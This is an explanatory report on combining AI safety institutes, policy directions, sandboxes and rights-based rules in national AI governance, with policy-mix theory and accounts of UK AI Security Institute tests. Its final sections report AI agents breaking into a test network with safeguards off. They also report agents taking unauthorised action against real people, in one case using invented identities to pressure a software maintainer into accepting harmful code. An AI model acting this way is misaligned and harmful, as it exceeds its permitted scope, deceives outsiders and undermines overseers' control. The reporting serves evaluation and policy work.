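# Combining AI safety institutes, policy directions, regulatory sandboxes and rights-based rules in national AI governance

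## What is a mixed AI governance portfolio, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A government's AI governance portfolio is the full set of official tools, or instruments, that it has in place for artificial intelligence at a stated date. These include laws, guidance, institutions such as testing bodies, and the budgets that pay for them. A provision is a single duty, power, prohibition or recommendation inside an instrument. A portfolio is mixed when it contains different kinds of instruments, as many do. In *Governing AI*, a UNESCO brief for parliamentarians, Gutiérrez (2026) sorts the world's AI laws and bills into nine approaches and notes that they often combine two or more.

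The parts of a portfolio serve different purposes, so a country's best-known AI document is a poor guide to its overall policy. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that a statute can create a duty and leave its operation to later rules, while a strategy can allocate money without giving anyone a right. Voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than any law but carry no penalty for ignoring it. India, for example, pairs a binding data-protection statute with voluntary AI guidelines.

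A description of a country's portfolio also depends on its date. In January 2025 the US administration revoked Executive Order 14110, which had directed federal work on AI safety and civil rights, and issued an order centred on American leadership and removing barriers to AI development. An account that combines the two orders into one portfolio misdescribes US policy, because they were never in force at the same time.

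### The four instruments

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Britain announced the first in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the mission to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. The institute was to test whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or acquire a weapon, whether its safeguards hold up against a determined attacker, and whether it can deceive its operators or copy itself. The institute is not a regulator, does not declare systems safe, and is not responsible for decisions to release them. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its public mandate to serious security risks.

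A policy direction is an official statement that steers regulators, agencies or firms, usually without creating new statutory duties for firms. In a 2023 white paper, for example, the British government asked regulators to apply five principles under their existing powers: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision and obtain redress. It did not create a general AI regulator. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, each have to work out what fairness requires in their own field.

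A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited scheme in which a firm develops or tests a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, the firm and the authority first agree on a written plan that sets the trial's objectives, conditions, methods and timeframe (European Commission, *Article 3*). The Act's amended text requires each member state to have at least one such sandbox running by 2 August 2027 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter VI*).

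A rights-based rule gives people affected by AI an enforceable claim to protections such as notice, explanation, human review, equal treatment or redress. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, a data law, contains such rights concerning automated decisions, so someone who read only the country's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, would miss them.

### Why the effects of AI are hard to predict

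These instruments would be much easier to design if officials knew what AI systems will be able to do in three years, who will use them, and for what. Recent predictions of AI capabilities have been poor.

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, the people with the best track records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

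Todd's forecasts were bolder than most, but some were still far too low. Todd joined a panel in August 2025 and formally forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. AI systems had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, for the end of 2026, but the score was already 53% at the end of 2025. The widest miss came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class, among the hardest in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

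Two of Todd's explanations matter for regulation. The first is that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. The second is that low test scores are misleading, because on the curve that progress has followed, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. A capability can therefore look negligible to a regulator shortly before it becomes large.

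Some forecasts are accurate, though. The research group Epoch AI checked predictions for the end of 2025 in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for software engineering and simple computer tasks were also fairly close, but the median for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. Hacking is one of the capabilities governments most want warning of. Most forecasters also expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. A government could therefore have acted too late on capabilities and too early on jobs in the same year.

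Better forecasts of capability would still leave much unknown, because a general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks and other firms can build it into many products. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, observe that a model acquires its capabilities in training, that every system built on the model inherits them, and that no single application reveals them. An inspector who examined a bank's customer-service chatbot would learn very little about whether the underlying model could help someone design a pathogen. The AI Act's concept of "intended purpose", the use that the supplier specifies in its instructions and sales material, fits such a model badly because the supplier may not know most of its uses in advance.

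Harm also depends on who deploys the system. EU legislators give an example in the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026. Bias in a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences can shut certain groups out of public services. Testing before sale cannot catch all such bias because, as the legislators note, it can result from the actions of the organisation using the tool as well as those of its supplier.

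### The Collingridge dilemma

The general form of this problem is older than modern AI. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that it has or will have harmful effects while it is still possible to change it. In the early stages, people can change the technology but don't know enough about its effects. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as he wrote in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. His example was the car. Its design and use were easy to change in 1908, but nobody could have predicted how much air pollution it would cause. By the time the pollution was obvious, too much else depended on cars for them to be changed easily.

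The AI Act has already run into both halves of the dilemma. Legislators adopted it without a specific ban on systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, and added one by amendment in July 2026, after "nudification" apps had spread widely. Conversely, they wrote detailed duties for high-risk systems before the technical standards that firms would need to comply were ready. Because the standards were late, the amendment moved the start of the duties for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the legal publisher Mondaq reports. General-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 also get extra time, with a compliance date of 2 August 2027, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

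Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem, so he advised people to keep several technical options open and make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes can be found quickly and cheaply and undone at little expense. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that ease of correction costs money, and that if nobody can predict anything about the harms, nobody can say how much of it is worth buying, or even what to monitor. Croy answers that prediction is a matter of degree, and that decision-makers should make sure some of the options they pursue are easy to correct, without demanding it of all of them.

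The forecasting record supports Croy, because people could say something useful about AI a year ahead but much less about the longer run. That leaves a government with two sensible aims, to learn more and to make mistakes easier to correct, and no single instrument is the best way to achieve both.

### Four types of risk

What a government needs to know and be able to correct depends on the kind of harm. Most harms fall into four types.

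Dangerous model capabilities are abilities a model has regardless of who uses it, such as helping to build a weapon, breaking into computer networks or resisting shutdown. They can show up in testing. In July 2026, the UK institute and two leading developers published accounts of AI agents that took unauthorized action against real systems and people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen such events across ten test runs.

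An AI system harms individuals' rights when its output deprives a particular person of something they were entitled to, for example when a biased screening tool rejects a job applicant who never learns why. Product failure in a regulated sector is more familiar, as when an AI component malfunctions in a medical device or a vehicle, where a regulator already has authority. Diffuse social or economic effects, such as a gradual loss of trust in what people read or a shift in the demand for labour, don't come from any single product and often have no identifiable victim.

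| Type of risk | Instrument likely to reach it first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model capabilities | AI safety institute | Its staff can test a model before anyone has suffered harm |
| Harm to individuals' rights | Rights-based rule | The affected person can act on a decision, whichever model lies behind it |
| Product failure within a regulated sector | Regulatory sandbox | The regulator watches the product in use before wide sale |
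| Diffuse social or economic effects | Policy direction | A government can order monitoring or fund training without naming a culprit |

"First" here refers to timing, not strength. The UK institute may find a dangerous capability and still have no power to keep the model off the market. The last row is the weakest match because a strategy can fund retraining, but nobody can enforce it against a slow change in the labour market. Some harms belong in more than one row. A nudification app combines a model capability with an injury to an identifiable person, and a government that treated it as only one of these would miss part of the remedy.

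### Hard law and soft law

Hard law creates legally enforceable duties, while soft law is official guidance that does not create them by itself. Most governance of general-purpose AI is soft law. Schwab and colleagues mapped the relevant provisions in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China, and found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. A quarter of the binding instruments define general-purpose AI, compared with nearly half of the non-binding ones. The mapping covers legal texts, so the 22% figure does not measure how far firms follow the guidance in practice.

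An act of parliament can give a government little power to penalize firms. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 allows the government to request information, issue guidance and publicly disclose non-compliance, but it contains no fines or criminal penalties for private companies. Singapore instead has detailed but voluntary frameworks for testing and managing AI.

Voluntary and binding measures can also be combined. Under the AI Act, companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models may rely on a voluntary code of practice to help show that they meet their binding duties. Following the code does not give them a legal presumption of compliance. Only formally adopted European standards can do that, and as of mid-2026 none existed for general-purpose models.

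### Duties on developers and duties on deployers

A rule's effect also depends on whom it binds. A developer builds the model. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as a hospital, an employer or a welfare office. Often another firm between them builds a product on the developer's model. In EU law, the "provider" is whoever puts a model or system on the market under its own name, usually the developer but sometimes a company that commissioned the work.

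The EU's new ban on non-consensual sexual imagery shows how legislators can divide responsibility for one harm between providers and deployers. A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system that is intended to produce such images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of producing such images. A retailer that uses a poorly safeguarded image generator to make ordinary catalogue pictures therefore does not break the ban, though the generator's provider may.

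The developer's duty applies early and covers every later use, while the deployer's duty covers circumstances the developer could not see but usually applies only once the system is in operation. Governments have focused heavily on regulating use. In the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, prohibitions target uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so enforcement can begin only after harm occurs. South Korea requires AI businesses, including developers, to assess and manage risks. But outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

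This is partly because none of the twenty jurisdictions hosts a company that develops frontier models, so each has to govern models from firms it cannot license or tax. The EU is in the same position, and the duties it imposes apply when a firm places a model on the European market.

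## Why use several instruments instead of one?

A government that wants both early warning of dangerous AI capabilities and fair treatment for job applicants has two targets, and one policy tool will rarely meet both. Tinbergen's rule, which the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen worked out in the early 1950s, holds that a policymaker with several independent targets needs at least as many independent instruments.

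Tinbergen treated a policy problem as a set of equations whose unknowns include the settings of the instruments. With two targets and one instrument, there are two equations but only one setting to adjust, and a single value satisfies both only by luck. Suppose a government can choose only how much documentation every AI supplier must file before sale, on a scale from 0 to 10. If hiring tools need a 3 and models that could help build weapons need an 8, every setting is wrong for at least one of them. Adding a second instrument that affects the two targets differently solves the problem.

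*N problems require N instruments* applies the rule to law. It argues that using a single legal instrument for two problems works badly, especially when one problem matters much more than the other, and that courts and legislators usually lack the evidence needed to find the best compromise.

The instruments have to be independent. The economist James Tobin (1990) pointed out in *On the theory of macroeconomic policy* that government budgets affect employment and prices in nearly the same proportions as interest rates do, so having both tools does not let a government hit separate targets for employment and prices. Two voluntary AI codes might have the same problem if both work only on firms that care about their reputation.

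Later writers often turned Tinbergen's rule into advice to match each goal with exactly one tool. Howlett and Rayner (2013) point out in *Patching vs Packaging in Policy Formulation* that Tinbergen himself was less rigid. He warned that redundant tools take money and information to run, but he also expected any complicated policy to use a mixture of tools.

### How uncertainty changes the number

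Tinbergen's rule assumes that the policymaker knows what each instrument will do. In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, Brainard (1967) found that a policymaker who is uncertain of these effects should generally use all available instruments, even with only one target.

The result takes a few lines to derive. Say that a government wants to close a gap of y∗ points on some scale of harm, and uses instrument i at strength xᵢ. Each unit of strength closes aᵢ points on average, but the true figure varies around that average with standard deviation sᵢ. The instruments are independent in a statistical sense, meaning that how well one works gives no clue to how well another works. On average, the part of the gap that remains is

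R = y∗ − (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …)

The government tries to minimise the expected squared error, which has two parts. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* calls them bias and variance. The bias contributes R², and the variance is s₁²x₁² + s₂²x₂² + … Using an instrument harder shrinks the first part and swells the second. A small increase in xᵢ lowers R² at the rate 2aᵢR and raises the variance at the rate 2sᵢ²xᵢ. At the best setting the two rates are equal, so

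xᵢ = aᵢR / sᵢ²

Substituting these settings into the equation for R gives R = y∗ / (1 + sum of aᵢ²/sᵢ²). The minimum expected squared error is then

y∗² / (1 + sum of aᵢ²/sᵢ²)

plus background noise, the variation that no instrument affects. Any instrument with some average effect makes the denominator larger, so adding it lowers the error.

With y∗ = 10, a = 1 and s = 0.5, each independent instrument adds 4 to the denominator. The table leaves out the background noise.

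| Instruments | Correlation of their effects | Best strength of each | Average gap left | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | n/a | 8.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Two | 0 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 11.1 |
| Three | 0 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 7.7 |
| Two | 0.5 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 15.8 |
| Two | 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 |

Tobin compares the policymaker to an investor who spreads money over several assets, and the last two rows show the limit of that comparison. If two instruments always succeed and fail together, the second adds nothing. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of instruments could not reduce the error below 11.1, the same error as with two independent instruments.

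A government should care more about whether its instruments fail for different reasons than about how many it has. An AI safety institute fails when its staff do not know what to test for. A right to challenge an automated decision fails when people never learn that a machine made it, or cannot afford to complain. These weaknesses are fairly separate, whereas a voluntary testing pledge and a voluntary code of practice both fail when a developer decides that cooperation costs too much.

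Brainard's model also implies that governments should be cautious. The government with one instrument uses it at strength 8, although strength 10 would close the whole gap on average. Economists have disputed this advice more than the advice to diversify. Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024) describes a central bank that responds timidly to inflation, ends up having to do just as much anyway, and has inflation further from its target. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a study from Australia's central bank, tested the advice on a small model of the Australian economy and found that, for most of the shocks it tried, uncertainty about the effects of policy justified somewhat stronger action. This result depends on looking at several periods rather than one, and AI policy also runs over many years.

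### Where the model fails for AI

The formula needs an average effect and a standard deviation for each instrument, and nobody has these for an AI safety institute or a sandbox. *Adapt or Perish* (Walker, 2014) uses the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. All three problems apply to AI. The model still gives a reason to look for instruments with different weaknesses, but a government cannot use it to decide how much to spend on each.

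Squared error is also a poor measure of catastrophe, and adding a disaster threshold weakens the case for caution much more than the case for using several instruments. Suppose that disaster follows if more than 5 of the 10 points remain, and that the instrument's effect follows a bell curve. At the model's cautious strength of 8, the chance of disaster is about 23%. It falls to 16% at strength 10 and 7% at strength 20, although strength 20 would overshoot the target by 10 points on average. A government that feared the disaster enough would accept the overshoot. Using two independent instruments at their cautious settings still helps, reducing the chance of disaster to 11%.

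The model leaves out fixed costs. An institute needs specialist staff and computing power before it can test anything, so splitting a budget that is only enough for one body between two may leave neither able to work. In the example, the second instrument reduces the error by 8.9 and the third by 3.4. If running each instrument cost the equivalent of an error reduction of 5, the government should stop at two.

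Finally, the model adds up the instruments' effects as if no instrument affected another. A sandbox can weaken a rule by relaxing it for the firms inside. An institute's test results can make a sector regulator more effective, but developers may stop cooperating with the testers if they expect to be fined for what the tests find. Researchers who study policy mixes have concentrated on this problem, mostly in environmental policy.

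### Which combinations work together

Gunningham, Grabosky and Sinclair set out the best-known account of how instruments combine in a 1998 book on environmental regulation, and Gunningham and Sinclair restate it in *Smart regulation* (2017). They argue that some combinations are complementary in any context, some are counterproductive, and the effects of others depend on the context.

A voluntary programme can complement a binding rule by asking for more than the rule requires. Under a US programme called 33/50, the Environmental Protection Agency encouraged firms to cut their releases of toxic chemicals further than the law required. The existing limits stayed in force, so firms that ignored the programme still had to meet the minimum. If the programme had asked only for what the law already required, it would at best have duplicated the law. The form of the binding rule also matters, because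 firms can choose to exceed a required result but have nothing to volunteer when the rule prescribes a particular technology. By the same reasoning, a voluntary AI code fits well with a law that sets a minimum level of resistance to misuse, and badly with a law that prescribes one particular filter.

Combining a carbon tax with a mandate to install specific energy-saving equipment is counterproductive, because the tax is meant to let each firm find its own cheapest way to cut emissions and the mandate takes that choice away. The same problem would arise in AI if a government made developers liable for harm, so that each looked for the cheapest effective precaution, and then dictated which precaution to take. Combining the two might still be worthwhile where the possible harm is far larger than any developer could pay for.

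Gunningham and Sinclair suggest that governments can make some awkward combinations of instruments work by using them in sequence, with the stronger one in reserve. They describe the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the US nuclear industry set up to regulate itself after a near meltdown. The institute relied on education, peer pressure and increasingly stern letters, and most plants responded. Some did not, and after five years of frustration the institute turned to the government regulator, which could close a plant. A voluntary scheme can therefore depend on a regulator's power to enforce. Japan's AI Promotion Act allows public naming but no fines, so it gives officials only some of the steps in such a sequence.

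Gunningham and Sinclair would not start with gentle measures if there is a serious risk of imminent irreversible or catastrophic damage, or if the regulator gets only one chance to influence the behaviour. Releasing a highly capable model whose files anyone can download could meet both conditions, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

Politicians may start with less coercive instruments for less principled reasons. Howlett and Rayner quote the Canadian scholars Doern and Wilson, who observed that politicians tend to respond to an issue first with the least coercive option, such as commissioning a study, creating a new unit of government or issuing a broad statement of intent. Another scholar, Woodside, pointed out in response that governments sometimes take a hard line from the start. Still, much early AI governance fits Doern and Wilson's description well, so the order in which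 a country adopted its AI instruments is weak evidence that anyone planned it.

### Criteria for judging a mix

Rogge and Reichardt (2015), who study policies for renewable energy, propose four characteristics by which to describe a mix.

The consistency of a policy mix is how well its elements fit together. At a minimum they must not contradict one another, and in a strongly consistent mix they reinforce one another. Rogge and Reichardt look for consistency among the government's objectives, among its instruments, and between the two. A country's AI instruments could be compatible with one another but too weak for its stated aims. Rogge and Reichardt report roughly this problem in German energy policy, where the instruments seemed inadequate to meet ambitious targets.

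Coherence concerns how governments make and carry out policy, for example whether ministries plan together and share information. Howlett and Rayner use the word to mean that a government's goals are compatible, so readers have to check which meaning a writer intends.

Credibility is the extent to which people find the policy believable and reliable. Comprehensiveness is the degree to which the instruments cover all the failures that call for action. An AI portfolio with an institute, a strategy and three sandboxes would score poorly on comprehensiveness if someone refused a loan by an algorithm could not contest the decision.

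These distinctions are useful mainly if firms respond to them. Rogge and Schleich (2018), in *Do policy mix characteristics matter for low-carbon innovation?*, surveyed German manufacturers of renewable power technology. Firms that considered the policy mix consistent and credible spent more on renewable energy innovation. Spending had no detectable relation to how comprehensive the instruments were or how coherent the policy process was.

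This finding is a reason to doubt that a government improves its portfolio simply by filling gaps. If each addition makes the whole less consistent or less believable, firms may respond less to all of it. But the finding should not be applied directly to AI. The survey measured perceptions in one industry, and its statistical link does not show which factor influenced the other. Also, German policy was meant to get those manufacturers to expand, whereas much AI governance is meant to get developers to take precautions they might prefer to skip.

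### Layering and deliberate design

Few governments design a portfolio from scratch, because they inherit data-protection laws, product-safety rules and regulators with their own habits. Howlett and Rayner describe several ways in which these mixes change. Layering means adding new elements without removing old ones, which typically leads to conflicting goals and instruments that work against each other. In drift, the policy stays the same while its surroundings change, sometimes because opponents who cannot repeal it block its renewal. Conversion means using existing instruments for new goals. Replacement, in which a government discards the old mix and starts again, is rare.

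Britain's 2023 white paper largely applied regulators' existing powers to AI, which is an example of conversion. The EU used layering when it added the AI Act on top of its data-protection law. Drift, in which a rule's effect changes because circumstances do, can happen without anyone planning it. The Act's concept of "intended purpose" came close to this as general-purpose models spread.

Layering persists because it is politically easy. An existing instrument usually has defenders, including the officials who run it and the firms that have adapted to it, and they may not object to a new instrument if theirs stays unchanged. The age of a mix therefore matters, as Migone and Howlett also note in *The purpose of policy portfolios*, because successive additions can damage its coherence.

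Howlett and Rayner distinguish packaging, in which designers create a new set of measures to work together, from patching, in which they deliberately repair an existing set, much as software companies issue updates. They do not conclude that governments should wait until they can start afresh. The EU's 2026 ban on systems that produce non-consensual sexual images was a patch, because legislators found and filled a specific gap in the Act. A good patch requires someone to check how the new measure affects the existing ones, a step that careless layering omits.

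### Adaptive policymaking

Patching usually happens after something has gone wrong. Walker, Rahman and Cave's *Adaptive policies, policy analysis, and policy-making* (2001) proposes planning for patches in advance, because there may be no fixed policy that performs well in every plausible future, but time will resolve many of the uncertainties. An earlier draft from the research organisation RAND, *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Civil Aviation Policymaking* (1997), already contained the main idea of separating what a government must do now from what it can defer until it knows more.

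Walker describes the method in five steps. Planners first define their goals and what would count as success. They then assemble a basic plan and list the conditions it needs to succeed. Next, they look for ways the plan could fail and take immediate precautions, including hedges against failures that may never happen. They also choose signposts, which are facts to monitor, and triggers, which are the values of those facts at which planners act. Lastly, they prepare the responses in advance, including the technical studies and the political and financial support.

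A hypothetical example shows how a trigger works. Suppose a government relies on voluntary testing, and this plan would fail if AI models could break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The government's signpost for this is the share of attempts in which the best available model breaks into a realistic practice network. The government wants a binding duty on developers to restrict such abilities to vetted users, and wants it in force before this share reaches 50%.

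The right trigger depends on how long the response takes. Suppose the odds of success double every three months, which roughly fits the curve Todd described for test scores. If drafting and passing the duty takes twelve months, the odds will double four times in that period. To have the duty in place when the success rate reaches 50%, the government has to start when the odds are 1 to 16, a success rate of about 6%. A minister who waited for 50% before starting would get the law a year late, when the success rate would be about 94%.

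A 6% success rate is hard to detect. A model with that ability has about a 55% chance of failing all of ten attempts. With fifty attempts, the chance of failing them all falls to about 5%. The institute therefore needs money for many more runs than a simple demonstration would take.

If parliament had already passed the duty in dormant form and a regulator could activate it within three months, the government could wait to trigger it until the success rate reached about 33%. By then the evidence would be much clearer and a false alarm less likely. The government should also decide in advance what would make it reconsider the whole plan. One such event would be the release of an equally capable model that anyone could download, since a duty to vet users would do little to restrict access to it.

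*How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (2019) proposes four criteria for signposts: relevance, observability, completeness and parsimony. The practice network does well on relevance and parsimony. It is incomplete because, for example, it gives no warning of AI-assisted fraud. Observability may be its worst weakness. Planners have used adaptive methods for flood protection on the Thames and in the Rhine Delta, where they don't need permission to measure the sea. AI developers, however, control access to their unreleased models, and they may know which test result would bring a new duty into force.

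Adaptive policy can also be credible to firms, which want stable rules, if governments publish in advance what will trigger a change and what that change will be. Rogge and Reichardt report that stability over time was among the main influences on how credible Germany's solar industry found government policy. Firms can plan for a pre-announced change more easily than for one like the EU's decision in July 2026 to postpone its high-risk duties less than a month before they were due to apply. Tobin similarly argued that economic policy rules should include responses to new information.

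### The case for a single statute

There is a reasonable argument that a government would do better to pass one clear law than to combine several instruments. It would need one set of definitions and one enforcement body. A small company could read it without hiring consultants to compare five overlapping guidelines, and someone harmed by an AI system would know where to complain. A single law might also be harder to evade. When several regulators share responsibility, a firm can claim that its product falls under the most lenient one, and each regulator can assume that another is dealing with the problem.

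Policy-mix theory supports this argument more than one might expect. Tinbergen worried about the expense of redundant tools. Gunningham and Sinclair warn against "smorgasbordism", the assumption that a government should use every complementary instrument instead of the fewest needed. They complain that governments that adopted the language of smart regulation often picked miscellaneous tools to suit their political rhetoric.

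Part of the disagreement is about what counts as one instrument. Tinbergen defines an instrument as anything a policymaker can set separately. By that definition, a statute that contains a testing duty, a ban and a right to an explanation gives the government three instruments, and the AI Act is a fairly elaborate mix even though it is a single statute. A government can therefore use several instruments and keep most of the clarity of one law.

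However, a law can require tests, but somebody with the right skills has to run or check them. Relying on one law also concentrates the risk of a mistake. If all its duties depend on one definition of "AI system" and that definition turns out to be too narrow, a firm that falls outside it escapes them all. In Brainard's terms, the correlation between the instruments is then close to 1, so the extra provisions add little protection. An older anti-discrimination law would still work, because it applies to an employer's decision whatever software the employer used.

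A single statute is most attractive where the harm is well understood and one prohibition covers it, or where a government lacks the people to run anything more complicated. A small country with few AI specialists might sensibly pass one short law, leave enforcement to an existing regulator, and use other countries' test results instead of opening an institute it cannot staff.

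## What can an AI safety institute find out, and what limits it?

An AI safety institute can prove that a model can do something dangerous by getting the model to do it. Proving that a model can't do something is much harder, because a model that fails a hacking test may lack the skill or may have had too little time, poor tools or a badly written task. An institute's warnings are therefore stronger evidence than its reassurances. The UK AI Security Institute, the oldest of these bodies, gave several warnings in 2026.

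### From access to publication

An institute first needs a model to test. The AI Security Institute describes voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft. Unlike ordinary customers, its staff can test some models before release and can switch off the developer's misuse filters to see what a model could do for someone who got around them. The institute needs no permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. In July 2026 it reported that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

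Staff then choose which risks to examine. The UK government's 2023 plan covered dangerous abilities, weak safeguards and harms to society such as bias, invasion of privacy and psychological effects. The government said it would do some of this work itself because tests that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge. A company may lack the knowledge to tell whether a model's advice about a weapon is correct.

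The tests range from cheap to very expensive. In a cheap test, staff put hundreds of questions to a model and software scores the answers. A very expensive one uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into on its own over many steps. The institute also attacks developers' safeguards and runs experiments with people, such as a large study of how chatbots persuade, which *Science* published in December 2025.

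Testing continues after release because some effects appear only in use. The 2023 plan was to study societal harms partly through usage data and incident reports. In 2026 the institute analysed 177,000 tools for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, to learn what people use the agents for.

The results go to the developer and the government, and some are made public. The timetable can be tight. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI published its system card, the document describing a model's abilities and risks, on 17 November. The institute published its own findings on 1 December, after the launch.

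Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk hacking help and extra vetting for people who wanted wider access. The institute may have influenced that decision, but the order of events doesn't show that it did. OpenAI had its own evidence and had already worked out what its top risk rating would require.

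All this takes money and skilled people. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, and in October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute gives away some of its tools, including Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, so countries with less money can build on them.

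### The Zero Energy network test

The institute's most striking result so far came from a cyber range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Staff did not plant a weak route for the model to find, as they had in earlier ranges. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

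The model may sometimes fail even though it succeeded in all twelve attempts. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of the same result. But the test conditions are a greater source of uncertainty than the number of runs.

| Condition | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| The developer's cyber safeguards were off | Overstates what an ordinary user could do |
| No security team was watching or responding | Makes the attack easier than on a well-defended network |
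| A setup error gave the models extra internal access at the start | Makes the attack easier, although the models had no login details |
| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | Unclear, because there were fewer ways in but also less to search |
| The models had no internet access | Probably makes the attack harder than a real one |

The test shows that the model can find and exploit a route that nobody built for it, which GPT-5.6 Sol never managed in the same range. It does not show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company. The institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because a model may be capable of more than any one network requires. It has not yet run other developers' models on Zero Energy, so the result can't show how OpenAI compares with its competitors.

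The result also shows that a single very hard test gives little warning if a government uses it as a trigger for new rules. Suppose a government had planned to start drafting a law once models broke into Zero Energy 6% of the time. It would have seen a success rate of zero for a model released in July and 100% for models available by November, with no intermediate results.

Easier tests had given some warning. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. To warn a government in time, an institute needs tests of increasing difficulty, including some that current models pass only sometimes. Building them takes a lot of work. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time the institute used it.

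Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote in a post that Constantin quotes, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The admission is awkward because the institute was founded to minimise surprise. But the government learned of the jump within weeks, and from its own staff rather than from an attack.

The National Cyber Security Centre published its practical advice, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the same day as the results. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of official security standards. It warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably defeat any well-protected organisation. It expected open-weight models to reach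 similar ability during 2027, and told organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet and install security fixes within hours.

Some findings go directly to the head of government. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, and his office published the letter the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute said at about the same time that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

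### The July 2026 testing incident

Four months earlier, AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations during the institute's own testing. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) records this in ten of the 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. Staff had switched off the developers' misuse filters and left the agents connected to the internet so that they could download tools.

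In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but concluded that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided only because people were careful.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often either model would behave this way elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

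The institute accepts part of the blame. Staff assumed that models with safety training would not need to be told to leave outsiders alone, so nobody gave the agents that instruction. Mistakes in some task descriptions made it appear that the agent could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. These mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour, since agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models and did not reassess it soon enough.

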